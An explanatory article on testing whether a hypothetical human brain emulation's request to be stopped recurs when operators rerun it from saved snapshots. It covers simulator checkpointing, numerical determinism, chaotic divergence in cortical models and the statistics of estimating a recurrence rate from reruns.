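# Testing the stability of a brain emulation's stop request with snapshots and reruns

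## Brain emulations, requests to stop and saved states

A whole-brain emulation is a running computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works and perhaps what it experiences. Nobody has yet built one of a human brain. If somebody does, and the emulation asks its operators to stop running it, they can load a state saved before the request, run it forward, and see whether the emulation asks again. No doctor can do this with a patient. But the result may be hard to interpret, and the emulation started from the saved state may also suffer.

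Researchers still use the definition of brain emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom set out in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). It involves scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In their terms, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, down to a chosen level of detail.

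*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulating a brain from imitating a person's output, and illustrates the difference with a diary. A language model trained on someone's diary will write convincingly in that person's voice. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, the diary model might write "please stop" because it is a plausible next line for that author, whereas in a faithful emulation the words would have the same kind of causes as in the person, which is a reason to take them seriously.

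### Fruit flies in simulated bodies

Brain emulation has progressed furthest in worms and fruit flies. It relies on the connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. In 2024 a consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026, and it is the largest brain map to date according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*.

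In March 2026, the company Eon Systems drew wide attention with a video of a fly brain model steering a virtual body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the mechanism. Virtual sugar or dust activates the model's sensory neurons. The model, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, computes a response, and a handful of descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain towards the body, set the fly's speed, turning, grooming and feeding. The 87-joint body then moves, which changes what the fly senses next. Brain and body exchange data every 15 milliseconds. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats.

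The company openly describes the emulation's limits. The controllers that move the legs learned by imitating real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should turn the body, and what the fly sees hardly affects what it does. Learning, hormonal change and internal state are largely absent. For example, the emulated fly has almost nothing that corresponds to hunger, which changes how a biological fly responds to sugar.

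Lifelike behaviour is also weak evidence of a faithful brain model. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a nematode worm to the body of a fly, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the realism can have owed little to the worm, and the team concluded that the exercise taught them nothing about either animal. After the September map, online stunts appeared to show fly brains playing video games. Mineault (2026) reviewed these in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most of those with available source code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title, which played a rhythm game, had overtrained on a single track. Mineault concluded that nobody has uploaded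 a fly.

Better evidence comes from examining activity inside the emulation. 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reported that researchers at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026 presented a model that links the fly's nerve cord to each of its 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sense organs. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of its descending neurons produced activity like that of the same neurons in living flies, and activating those neurons made the digital fly turn. This work compares the causes of movement as well as gait, but only for one group of cells and one kind of movement.

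The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at the level of single connections is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these were feasibility tests with simplified neurons and did not model any particular person. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimated that full emulations of the fly and zebrafish brains were three to eight years away and that a human one was likely a few decades away.

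### Why an early human emulation might be impaired

A fault here means a defect of the scan, the model or the hardware that makes an emulation work differently from the brain it copies. The fly models show where faults would come from. A connectome records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but Mineault points out that it omits the strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of the cells. The simplest fly model gives every neuron the same properties and scales all its connections by one constant, which its makers found by trial and error. Recordings of brain activity help fill the gaps, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often fit more than one set of values. Most models also omit neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond. In people, these chemicals play a large part in mood and pain, so an emulation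 that got them slightly wrong might talk and remember normally but still feel dreadful.

Checking the emulation against the original person would be difficult, because mapping a brain at this resolution means preserving it after death and cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick. The operators cannot scan the living brain again or ask the person whether they would also want to stop.

Anders Sandberg, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, said in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans might lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, describes a worse scenario, a concern shared by several philosophers, in which engineering errors cause large-scale suffering that the researchers cannot detect.

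Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that an emulation has at least two sources of mental disorder: flaws that its builders introduce, and features of the human brain that they copy correctly. They reason that if mental functions are functions of the brain, and the human brain is prone to disorder, then a model that reproduces all the brain's functions will be too. This depends on the copy being complete, which early ones will not be, but the conclusion matters for anyone trying to find the cause of a stop request. A despairing emulation could be a bad copy of a cheerful person, a good copy of a depressed one, or a good copy of a healthy person who is unhappy about having woken up in a computer.

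### What to assume about the emulation's mind

None of this settles whether an emulation can suffer. Until that is known, Sandberg (2014) proposed in *Ethics of brain emulations*, we should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the system it copies, and treat it accordingly. He started with animals. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, researchers should treat pinching the emulated tail as cruel too, and should give the emulated mouse virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system. Under the same rule, they should treat a human emulation as if it had a human mind.

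People can follow the rule without concluding that an emulation is conscious. The mistake they risk is spending care and money on software that feels nothing. MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* quotes Sandberg on this problem. He reasons that if ethics forbids pulling the plug on a biological human, it forbids doing so to the corresponding emulation, and that laboratories might end up with many emulation "patients" who use significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Michael Cook, who wrote the article, takes such consequences as a sign that something is wrong with grounding moral protection in the capacity to suffer. He may be right, but he is also betting that these dilemmas will never arise. An operator facing an emulation that says it is in pain would still have to decide what to do, and ignoring it would have the worst outcome if the emulation is right.

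Under the rule, an emulation's stop request has the same weight as one from a person in the same condition, but the emulation also has the same protection against being switched off as that person would. These two considerations can conflict, and the rule does not require the operators to comply with the request.

Operators would have reason to hesitate over a request to stop, because it might come from a fault. One fault might garble the path from thought to speech, so that the emulation asks to stop without wishing to. Another might cause real and constant pain, which would both explain the request and justify it. It may be impossible to tell these cases apart by inspecting the machine. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that building an emulation requires a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, but no understanding of what the whole is doing. An operator could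 therefore have a complete record of every simulated neuron and still not know why the emulation asked to stop.

The stability of a stop request affects how operators should respond to it. If slightly different events that afternoon would have prevented the request, deleting the emulation because of it looks rash. If the request recurs under almost any conditions, it is harder to dismiss as a passing glitch, although a permanent fault could also produce a very stable request. A doctor who doubts a patient's request can ask again the next day, but the patient will remember the first conversation. Operators can restore an emulation to a state saved before that conversation and ask again without it remembering.

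### Snapshots, reruns and forks

The state of a running emulation at any moment is a very long list of numbers that describes the condition of every simulated neuron and connection. Each running copy is called an instance. A snapshot, which programmers usually call a checkpoint, is a stored record of the complete state at one moment. A saved game of computer patience is a small example, since the file records the position of every card, including those face down.

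A rerun is a new instance that the operators start from a snapshot and run forward, as a player might resume a saved game. It does not undo anything that has already happened to the original. The new instance remembers everything up to the snapshot and nothing after it, so its memory would not show that it is a rerun.

An exact replay uses the same state, inputs, random numbers and arithmetic, so every step repeats. The player makes the same moves, the program turns up the same cards, and the game ends the same way. Random numbers can repeat because a program normally calculates them from a starting number, the random seed, and the same seed gives the same shuffle.

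In a varied rerun, the operators change something, such as the seed, the wording of a question or the room the emulation seems to be in. Changing the seed is like reopening a saved card game and reshuffling the cards still face down. These runs may diverge, and Sandberg and Bostrom's definition allows for that, provided each run stays within the range expected of the original brain under the same noise.

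Forking means starting two or more instances from one snapshot to treat them differently and compare them. For example, two players might open the same saved game, and one might play cautiously while the other takes risks. Because the games were identical up to the fork, any difference between them must come from how they were played or from chance.

The recurrence rate is the share of reruns, from a specified snapshot under specified conditions, in which the stop request appears again. If it appears in seven of ten reruns, the rate is 70 percent. Subject-hours are the total hours that all instances live through, so ten instances that each live through half an hour add up to five subject-hours.

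The operators have extreme power here. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who count going back to a save point among the "godlike powers" of whoever runs a simulated world. They conclude that this person also has a god's obligations.

### A request after eight hours

Suppose a laboratory starts an early emulation of a human brain at nine in the morning and runs it at the speed of a biological brain. At five in the afternoon, the emulation asks the operators to stop it. By then the system has saved 64 snapshots, one at the start and another every 7.5 minutes, with the last taken 7.5 minutes before the request.

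The operators pause the original while they decide whether to test the request. No computation runs during a pause, so the emulation presumably experiences nothing, and the operators can take a week to decide without making it wait. The request could mean that the emulation wants a rest or that it wants to be deleted. A pause gives it a rest and still lets the operators delete it later, whereas deleting it without keeping a snapshot can't be undone.

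Testing the request means starting new instances of the emulation. A rerun from the first snapshot to the moment of the request takes eight subject-hours, and a rerun from the last snapshot takes an eighth of a subject-hour. If the original spent its day in distress, the new instance may well do the same, and philosophers disagree about whether a repeated experience counts as further suffering. The operators therefore need to know what they hope to learn before they start a rerun, and they might have three questions in mind.

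The emulation may have made the request only because a random fluctuation just before five o'clock led it to voice a passing low mood. With different random numbers, it might have gone on talking about something else.

The request may depend on how operators asked the emulation or how they treated it. For example, an operator might have asked "Do you want us to stop?" in a way that invited a yes, or left the emulation alone for hours in a silent room with nothing to look at.

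Is the request a considered wish, one the emulation would still hold once it understood what stopping meant and what else the operators could offer it?

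## When a restored state repeats itself and when it diverges

To learn whether a random fluctuation produced the five o'clock request, the operators would have to rerun the end of the afternoon, changing only the random numbers. Neuroscientists already do this with simulated pieces of cortex. They can also make a run repeat itself exactly, but this takes more care than one might expect, and an exact repeat gives almost no evidence of how firmly the emulation wants to stop.

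### What a snapshot has to contain

The most obvious thing to save is each neuron's membrane potential, the voltage across its outer membrane. If this voltage rises far enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its fibre to the synapses, where it influences other neurons. A neuron's next response also depends on quantities that change more slowly, such as how many of its ion channels are open and how much chemical transmitter its synapses have left after recent firing. The snapshot should also include the connection strengths, since learning changes them during the run, and the spikes that have left one neuron but not yet reached the next, which are easier to forget.

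The NEST simulator's tutorial *Store and restore a network simulation* shows the effect of an incomplete snapshot. It runs a network of 2,500 neurons for one second and saves only the connections, their strengths and the membrane potentials. The original network then runs for another second with its full state, while a network reloaded from the file fires somewhat differently. A second reload with the same random seed produces exactly the same spikes as the first reload, and a third with a new seed produces different ones. Two reruns can therefore match each other while both differ from the original run, and operators would miss this if they compared the reruns only with each other.

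Hans Ekkehard Plesser of the Norwegian University of Life Sciences explained on the NEST users' mailing list that such a reload loses the spikes in transit and the internal state of the routines that solve some neurons' equations. He added that the random number generators restart from a different point.

NEURON, another simulator, saves more. According to its documentation, a *SaveState* file holds the simulated time, voltages, membrane and synapse state variables, connection weights and all undelivered spikes. A later version, *BBSaveState*, can restore a model on a different number of processors, but modellers must add their own code to save the position in the random number sequence. The developers intend a restored simulation to continue identically, but they call this "more an experimental question than an assertion" because a model may depend on something that the file omits.

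Brian 2, a third simulator, has a *restore function* with a setting that controls whether it restores the state of the random number generator along with the network. By default it doesn't, so the restored network receives fresh random numbers and a noisy simulation can diverge from the original run. With the setting on, even a noisy simulation continues exactly as before.

An emulation with a virtual body also needs a snapshot of that body and its surroundings. *Simulation*, part of the documentation for the physics engine MuJoCo, lists joint positions and velocities, the activation of simulated muscles, stored sensor readings, outside forces and the clock. It also lists the accelerations from the previous step, which the engine uses as a first guess when it solves the next one. Omitting them changes the next step very slightly, but in many physical systems such differences grow exponentially,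 so the rerun's movements soon differ from the original's. The operators would also need to record everything anyone said to the emulation, so that they could play back each sound at the same simulated time.

### Keeping the arithmetic the same

A rerun from a complete snapshot, with the same inputs and random numbers, can still give a different result because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. *Mitigating Computer Limitations in Replicating Numerical Simulations of a Neural Network Model* (2022) gives an example that uses a summation method designed to reduce rounding errors. Adding 0.1 three times and then subtracting 0.3 gives exactly zero, but starting with 0.1 minus 0.3 and then adding 0.1 twice gives about 0.00000000000000003.

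To compute a neuron's next voltage, a brain simulator adds up the currents from its synapses. In *Estimating numerical error in neural network simulations on Graphics Processing Units*, Turner and Nowotny (2015) explain that a graphics processor may handle each synapse in a separate thread, and the threads add their currents to the total in no guaranteed order. The rounding can then differ each time the simulation runs. They wrote that results from these processors are never exactly reproducible.

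A simulation can produce nearly identical spikes on different processors. *Brian2GeNN* (2020) describes a test in which a network of 16,000 neurons ran for ten simulated seconds on ordinary and graphics processors. With double-precision numbers, which carry about 16 digits, every spike fell in the same time step on both. With single precision, about 7 digits, every neuron still fired the same number of spikes on both, and only nine neurons had any spike that moved by more than one step. However, ten seconds is much shorter than an eight-hour day, and identical spikes do not prove that every voltage was identical.

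Engineers who train AI models have also needed exact repetition, and *CertiSum* (2026) describes two ways to get it. One is to add numbers in the same order every time, which is enough for repeated runs of the same set-up. The other is to hold the running total in a store wide enough that no rounding happens until the end, so any order gives the same answer. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents the training of one model, distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility, which people often confuse. A deterministic program repeats itself on one machine, while a bitwise reproducible one gives the same result, down to the last binary digit, on different kinds of hardware. An exact replay on the original computer needs only determinism, but if the laboratory has replaced its machines since the snapshot, the replay needs bitwise reproducibility.

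Analogue hardware can't guarantee that a restored state will repeat itself. On an analogue chip, physical circuits stand in for neurons, and the voltage on a capacitor represents the membrane potential. In *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks*, Pfeil, Jordan and colleagues (2016) used a chip called Spikey, which has 384 such neurons and runs about 10,000 times faster than biology. Two runs with identical settings and stimulation generally produced different activity because of electronic noise and changes in conditions such as the chip's temperature.

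A complete snapshot of Spikey is also impossible, because the chip records the membrane potential of only one neuron at a time. A better chip might read out every voltage, but only to a limited precision, and the next run would have new noise. The order of operations also affects results in analogue computing, as it does in digital computing. In early experiments, *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations* (2023) found this effect after a few dozen repetitions, far fewer than it takes to appear through digital rounding. Every rerun of an emulation on such hardware would be a varied rerun, and the operators could not turn the variation off.

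### What an exact replay can reveal

Suppose the emulation runs on digital hardware and the operators have held everything fixed. At each step, the program calculates the next state from the current state, the inputs and the next random numbers:

state(t + 1) = F(state(t), inputs(t), random numbers(t))

If all three match the original at the first step, the resulting state matches too, and the same holds at every later step. The emulation will ask to stop at the same moment and in the same words.

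A hundred exact replays therefore count as only one observation. Suppose that, given the emulation's state at the last snapshot, the request had only a 1 percent chance of occurring, and the noise in the original run happened to produce it. Every exact replay would reproduce that noise, and so the request. The operators would see the request in all hundred replays, even though it would be absent from about 99 of 100 reruns with different noise.

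Exact replay does have one use, exposing passing hardware errors. A stray particle or an unstable power supply can flip a single binary digit in a computer's memory, and the flip will almost certainly not happen again at the same place and time. The software that accompanies *OPEN-1B* lets outsiders audit any step of the model's training on ordinary hardware. The operators of an emulation could similarly restore the last snapshot, replay 7.5 minutes and compare the result, digit by digit, with the state of the paused original. To check the whole day, they could replay from each of the 64 snapshots and compare each result with the next saved state. That would take eight subject-hours, a real harm if repeated suffering counts as further suffering.

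A mismatch between the replay and the original could come from a flipped digit, a change in the order of addition, or something missing from the snapshot, as in the NEST tutorial. The pattern of mismatches could help distinguish an incomplete snapshot, which should cause mismatches in nearly every interval, from a single flipped digit, which should affect only the interval in which it occurred. The operators would do best to confirm that their system can replay exactly before they need it to, using a network too small for anyone to worry about.

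A perfect match between the replay and the original run would rule out a transient error during the replayed interval, but little else. A damaged processor that makes the same mistake every time would make it again in the replay, although a replay on different hardware might reveal it. The replay would not reveal errors in the scan or the model, because it copies them, or an error that occurred before the snapshot, because the effects are already in the saved state.

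Even if the operators found a flipped digit, they would not know that it had caused the request. A clean run might lack the request simply because even a trivial disturbance changes what the emulation does later. How likely that is depends on how strongly a brain amplifies small disturbances.

### How quickly varied reruns separate

*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) measured this in a model of a small block of cortex from a two-week-old rat, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. Most of the model's randomness comes from the synapses. As in living tissue, an arriving spike often fails to release any transmitter, and sometimes a synapse releases transmitter without a spike. The model also includes ion channels that open and close at random in 1,137 of the neurons, and a very weak noisy current into every cell.

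The team let the model run without outside input, saved its full state and resumed it twice with different random seeds. They repeated this for 40 saved states. For each pair of runs, they compared each neuron's membrane potential in the two runs. They measured the typical size of the difference (the root-mean-square deviation) and the correlation, which shows whether the two voltages rose and fell together.

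The difference between the two runs passed half its final value within 20 milliseconds. The team fitted an exponential decay to the first 40 milliseconds. Its time constant, the time in which similarity falls to about 37 percent of its starting value, was 22.7 milliseconds for the deviation and 11.5 milliseconds for the correlation. The real curve is not quite exponential, and the two runs remained slightly more alike than runs that had never shared a state for about 400 milliseconds by deviation and 200 by correlation. Surrounding the block with six others, for about 220,000 neurons in all, barely changed the result.

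The runs diverged even without fresh random noise. In another set of runs, the team fixed the sequence of random numbers, so the noise was the same each time, and added one extra spike to one neuron a tenth of a millisecond after restoring the state. The runs separated more slowly but eventually differed about as much. A pulse of current into every cell, near the weakest the simulator could resolve, eventually had the same effect, though half the time the first extra or missing spike took more than a quarter of a second to appear. Mathematicians call a system chaotic if it amplifies tiny differences in this way.

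Each synapse in the team's model draws a random number when a spike arrives, so one extra spike uses up a number and shifts the sequence for every spike after it. The team saw similar divergence when it repeated the test with synapses that use no random numbers, which confirmed that the network itself was chaotic. Forking an emulation whose synapses draw random numbers this way would cause a similar problem. If operators start two instances with the same seed and change only the wording of a question, the noise will stop matching soon after the spikes do, and the operators can't attribute every later difference to the wording.

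An older and much larger model behaved similarly. Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, simulated a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. They took the brain's shape and long-range wiring from a scan of a human brain, the local circuits from cats and the neurons' firing properties from rats. They switched off all noise and ran the model twice from the same state. In one run, they added a spike to one neuron in the frontal cortex. This led to a growing number of added and missing spikes, and in less than half a second the whole model cortex was in a different state.

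Removing a spike had the same effect, and neither the type of neuron nor its location made a significant difference. On average, the overall electrical activity took 400 milliseconds to move one standard deviation away from its original course. This is not directly comparable to the much shorter time for the rat model, because Izhikevich and Edelman tracked the summed activity of an entire cortex without noise, while Nolte and colleagues tracked individual cells with noise. Larger networks diverged faster, though Izhikevich and Edelman did not study this in detail.

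In the example of the eight-hour day, the last snapshot precedes the request by 450 seconds, more than a thousand times as long as either model took to diverge. If a human emulation resembles these models, a new seed will give it an entirely different pattern of spikes well before five o'clock. A flipped digit that added one spike could do the same. So if the operators found such an error, and the request was absent from a clean replay, the error might have contributed no more to the request than any of the billions of ordinary spikes that afternoon. They would have to check whether the request was also common in varied reruns without the error.

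### Reliable responses in chaotic circuits

Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure how to interpret their result. Individual spikes may be too volatile to matter, with only statistical patterns of firing being important, or every spike may help shape the state of the brain and hence the details of behaviour. To support the second reading, they cited experiments in which stimulating a single neuron in a rat's cortex affected how the animal responded in a detection task. Those experiments show only that one cell can sometimes matter, which is a much weaker claim than that every spike does.

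The rat model itself provides stronger evidence for stability. Nolte and colleagues gave every run the same input from the thalamus, which relays touch to the cortex, using spikes recorded from rats while their whiskers moved. When the team restored a state mid-stimulus and resumed it with two different seeds, the overall pattern of firing looked almost identical in both runs. The voltages of individual neurons still drifted apart as fast as before, but they settled at a higher average correlation than without input, moving between about 0.1 and 0.4. A small group of neurons fired at nearly the same millisecond in trial after trial.

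The input was weak, supplying 7 percent of the connections onto neurons in one layer of the cortex and less than 3 percent in another. When the team stopped the neurons from receiving one another's responses to the input, most became much less reliable. The internal wiring that amplified noise in an undisturbed circuit also helped the circuit respond consistently to a signal.

Lajoie, Lin and Shea-Brown (2013), in *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive*, found a similar mixture in a simpler network of 1,000 neurons. They fed it the same fluctuating signal from 30 random starting states. The network was chaotic throughout and much of its firing was unreliable, yet at many moments a neuron's spikes lined up across the trials. A conversation or a steady pain signal might keep an emulation's reruns similar in this way, while hours in a silent room would leave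 them freer to diverge.

Coarse measures also vary less than fine ones. In the rat model, most neurons' spike counts over a second were much steadier than purely random firing would produce, even though spike timing diverged. *Credibility, Replicability, and Reproducibility in Simulation for Biomedicine and Clinical Applications*, a 2018 review, defines replicating a neural simulation as getting identical spike times and state variables, and reproducing it as getting the same result, which depends on what one counts as a result. A varied rerun will fail to replicate the original almost immediately, but operators investigating a stop request need only check whether it reproduces the request.

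A faulty emulation might be more or less changeable than the person it copies. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) varied how abruptly simulated neurons start their spikes. Many neurons contributed to the chaos continuously when spikes started gradually, but when they started abruptly, the network was nearly stable for long periods between short bursts of intense chaos. The firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes hardly changed, so an emulation could have the wrong degree of chaos and still look normal by those common measures. How often it repeats its stop request across reruns might then reflect the fault as much as the person.

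None of these models makes decisions or has language or wishes, so we can't use them to learn how much a stop request would vary between reruns. Everyday life suggests that the request could stay the same or change. People give the same answer whenever someone asks their name, although their neurons presumably never fire in quite the same pattern twice. But if they are asked to pick a number between one and a hundred, they may well choose differently a minute later. Nobody knows which of these an emulation's stop request would resemble, and the answer may differ between emulations.

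## Measuring how often a request recurs

In 1959 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld imagined asking a Mr Brown whether he was in favour of the United Nations, erasing his memory of the question, and asking him again. Mr Brown is unsure, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. After many rounds, the share of yes answers shows how far he leans towards yes. Nobody can do this to a person, but the operators of an emulation could do something very similar by rerunning it from a snapshot many times and counting how often it asks to stop.

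Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick borrowed Mr Brown for their 1968 textbook on mental testing. They needed to define a person's "true score" on a test, and they chose the average that the person would get over endless repetitions, with the memory of each one washed away before the next. Any single result is then the true score plus an error:

observed score = true score + error

Suppose a yes scores 1, a no scores 0, and Mr Brown would say yes in 70 percent of rounds. His true score is his average, 0.7, so each yes has an error of +0.3, each no has an error of −0.7, and the errors average out to zero over many rounds. The word "error" is misleading because it means only a difference from the average, and Mr Brown may mean his no as sincerely as his yes. Similarly, if an emulation asks to stop in seven reruns out of ten, the other three did not necessarily go wrong.

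### From Mr Brown to reruns

The idea of averaging out errors comes from astronomy, where one measurement of a planet's position doesn't affect the next. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, explain that it fails with people because they learn from a test, get tired and become used to the procedure, so their later answers depend on their earlier ones.

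*Test–retest stability of patient experience items derived from the national GP patient survey* describes the difficulty of choosing how long to wait before asking again. If the wait is short, people may recall their first answer and repeat it, but if it is long, what the researchers want to measure may have changed. In that survey, for example, some patients could have seen a doctor again before they filled in the second questionnaire. People may also remember their answers even after a long wait, so a repeated answer might come from memory or from an unchanged opinion. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) therefore tested how well members of a survey panel remembered their answers after four months.

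Restoring a snapshot removes the emulation's memory of earlier runs, along with the tiredness and practice they produced. It resets the emulation's entire state, including its mood, whereas Lazarsfeld's brainwashing removes only the memory of the question. The operators then give each rerun a new random seed, since exact replays would all give the same answer.

Borsboom and colleagues call Lazarsfeld's story a functional thought experiment, meaning that it serves a purpose within a theory. Most famous thought experiments, such as Galileo's about a heavy and a light object tied together and dropped, are arguments for or against a theory. In Lazarsfeld's story, we picture the brainwashed Mr Brown's answers as throws of a die to understand what a probability could mean for one person's answer. If we accept that picture, the mathematics of dice applies to him. The story gives no evidence that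 classical test theory is correct, and it can't show whether real people resemble dice in this way.

Borsboom and colleagues add that truly independent repeated observations of the same thing do not exist in the real world, although throws of dice come close enough for practical purposes. Reruns with separate seeds should come about as close, because each starts from the same stored numbers and none can affect another. The operators could estimate the true score by counting how often the request recurs, so it would no longer be an imaginary quantity.

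The reruns would still measure only how this emulation responds to one question. The variation between reruns comes from noise in the model, so if its simulated synapses are more erratic than real ones, the share of stop requests may differ from what the original brain would have produced. A true score also applies to only one question. Mr Brown might have different true scores for "Are you in favour of the United Nations?" and "Should we leave the United Nations?", and neither need match any settled opinion he holds. Likewise, a stop request with a true score of 0.9 might not reflect a considered wish.

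### What counts as a recurrence

The recurrence rate corresponds to Mr Brown's true score, and the operators need to define it before the first rerun. In the example of the eight-hour day, they might define it as the share of reruns from the 4:52 snapshot in which the emulation, within 15 minutes and without prompting, asks to be stopped. Each rerun would use a new seed and the same surroundings as the original. Changing any part of this definition could change the rate.

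The choice of snapshot decides how much of the day the reruns share, including any bad hour that led to the request.

The length of the time window matters because reruns diverge. An instance in the same mood as the original might finish a sentence first and ask at 5:01, and its request would be missed if the window closed at 5:00. A very long window can inflate the count, since almost anyone might ask for a break eventually. It also takes more subject time. With a 15-minute window, each rerun takes a quarter of a subject-hour, or less if the operators pause the instance as soon as it asks.

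Spontaneous requests and answers to a question need separate rates. Suppose the emulation brings up stopping unprompted in three reruns out of ten, but would say yes in nine out of ten if an operator asked whether it wanted to stop. The lower rate may only show that the topic seldom comes up, and the higher one may partly reflect how the operator worded the question. If the original request was spontaneous, the matching test is to let the emulation run without asking and see whether it makes the request again. Asking is quicker and so creates fewer subject-hours, but it doesn't measure how often the emulation makes the request unprompted.

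The operators also have to decide which words count as the same request. "I can't do this any more" might be a stop request or a complaint about a dull task, and "let me rest" might mean a pause when the original request was for deletion. One sensible precaution is to write the rules in advance and have the transcripts judged by someone who doesn't know what result the operators hope for.

The original request shouldn't be counted with the results of the reruns. The operators started the test because the emulation asked to stop, so the original run would contain a request however low the recurrence rate was. If they ran a thousand emulations and tested the only one that asked to stop, counting its first request would make a fluke look more common than it is.

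### The uncertainty left by ten reruns

Suppose the operators make ten reruns and the request comes back in nine. The observed share is 0.9, but the underlying rate, which they would approach in an endless series of reruns, could be higher or lower. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. They calculate it by a method that should capture the underlying rate in 95 out of 100 such experiments. The usual textbook formula is:

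p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed share and n is the number of reruns. If the emulation asks to stop in nine of ten reruns, the interval is 0.71 to 1.09, which includes impossible rates. The result is worse if it asks in all ten, because the interval then runs from 1 to 1, as if ten reruns had proved that the request always recurs.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the formula is also inaccurate in less extreme cases. When the true rate is 0.5, its supposed 95% interval contains that rate 95.1 percent of the time with 17 observations but only 91.9 percent of the time with 40, so more data can make the interval less reliable. For 40 or fewer observations, they recommend either of two alternatives. The easier one to calculate comes from a 1927 paper by Edwin Wilson.

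The textbook formula uses the observed share to estimate how much results vary by chance. After ten requests in ten reruns, it concludes that they don't vary at all. Wilson's method instead tries every possible rate, works out how much results would vary at that rate, and keeps the rates from which the observed share isn't too far away. With z = 1.96, this gives:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

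| Requests | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Subject-hours, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.71 to 1.09 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 2.5 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.77 to 1.03 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 5 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 25 |

If an emulation asks to stop in nine of ten reruns, the result is compatible with a recurrence rate anywhere from about 60 percent to nearly 100 percent. Even an emulation with a recurrence rate of 72 percent would ask in all ten reruns about 4 percent of the time. Using a hundred reruns instead of ten narrows the range of compatible rates by about two-thirds, but it takes ten times as many subject-hours.

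Ten reruns are still enough to rule out some explanations. If the five o'clock request had only a 1 percent chance of occurring in each run, the operators would see it two or more times in ten reruns less than half a percent of the time. Operators who were worried that the rate might be 1 percent may not need to know whether it is 80 or 90 percent.

### Many reruns from one afternoon

The intervals in the table describe the emulation as it was at 4:52. For that moment, reruns with separate seeds are independent observations and the calculation is valid. The operators may care more about whether this person would ask to stop on most days, or at most times of day. For that purpose the reruns are not independent, because they all start from the same mood, the same memories and perhaps the same headache. Even a hundred reruns would measure only how often the person asks to stop when starting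 from that one state.

Medical researchers face this problem when they recruit patients through a few doctors. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial with four doctors and 32 patients each. Patients who share a doctor tend to resemble one another, so the 128 patients provided only as much information as 84 unrelated patients. A journal rejected the paper on the trial, partly because the trial was too small for its purpose.

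The same correction applies to reruns, with snapshots in place of doctors:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of reruns, m is the number from each snapshot, and r is the correlation between reruns that share a snapshot. More exactly, r is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between snapshots. It is 0 if every snapshot has the same recurrence rate, and 1 if reruns from the same snapshot always agree but some snapshots differ from others. When r is 1, only the number of snapshots matters. If half the snapshots had a recurrence rate of 0.89 and half had a rate of 0.11, r would be about 0.6.

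With four snapshots, five reruns from each and r = 0.6, the effective number is 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 6. Doubling the reruns to 40 from the same four snapshots raises it only to 6.25, and further reruns could never raise it to 7. If the operators had spread the original 20 reruns over ten snapshots, two from each, the effective number would have been 12.5. Killip and colleagues likewise advise doctors that adding clusters helps more than enlarging them.

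*A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* adapts Wilson's method to surveys by replacing n with the effective number, and the same substitution can be used for reruns. Suppose the request recurs in 18 of the 20 reruns from four snapshots. Treating the reruns as 20 independent observations gives an interval of 0.70 to 0.97. Using an effective number of about 6 widens it to 0.50 to 0.99, so the emulation might ask to stop only half the time.

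This correction requires a value for r, which nobody knows for any emulation. Killip and colleagues report that r is usually between 0.01 and 0.02 in human studies, but patients who share a doctor have far less in common than instances that share a brain state. The researchers recommend estimating r with a pilot study, which for an emulation means creating more instances. An estimate from only four snapshots would also be very rough.

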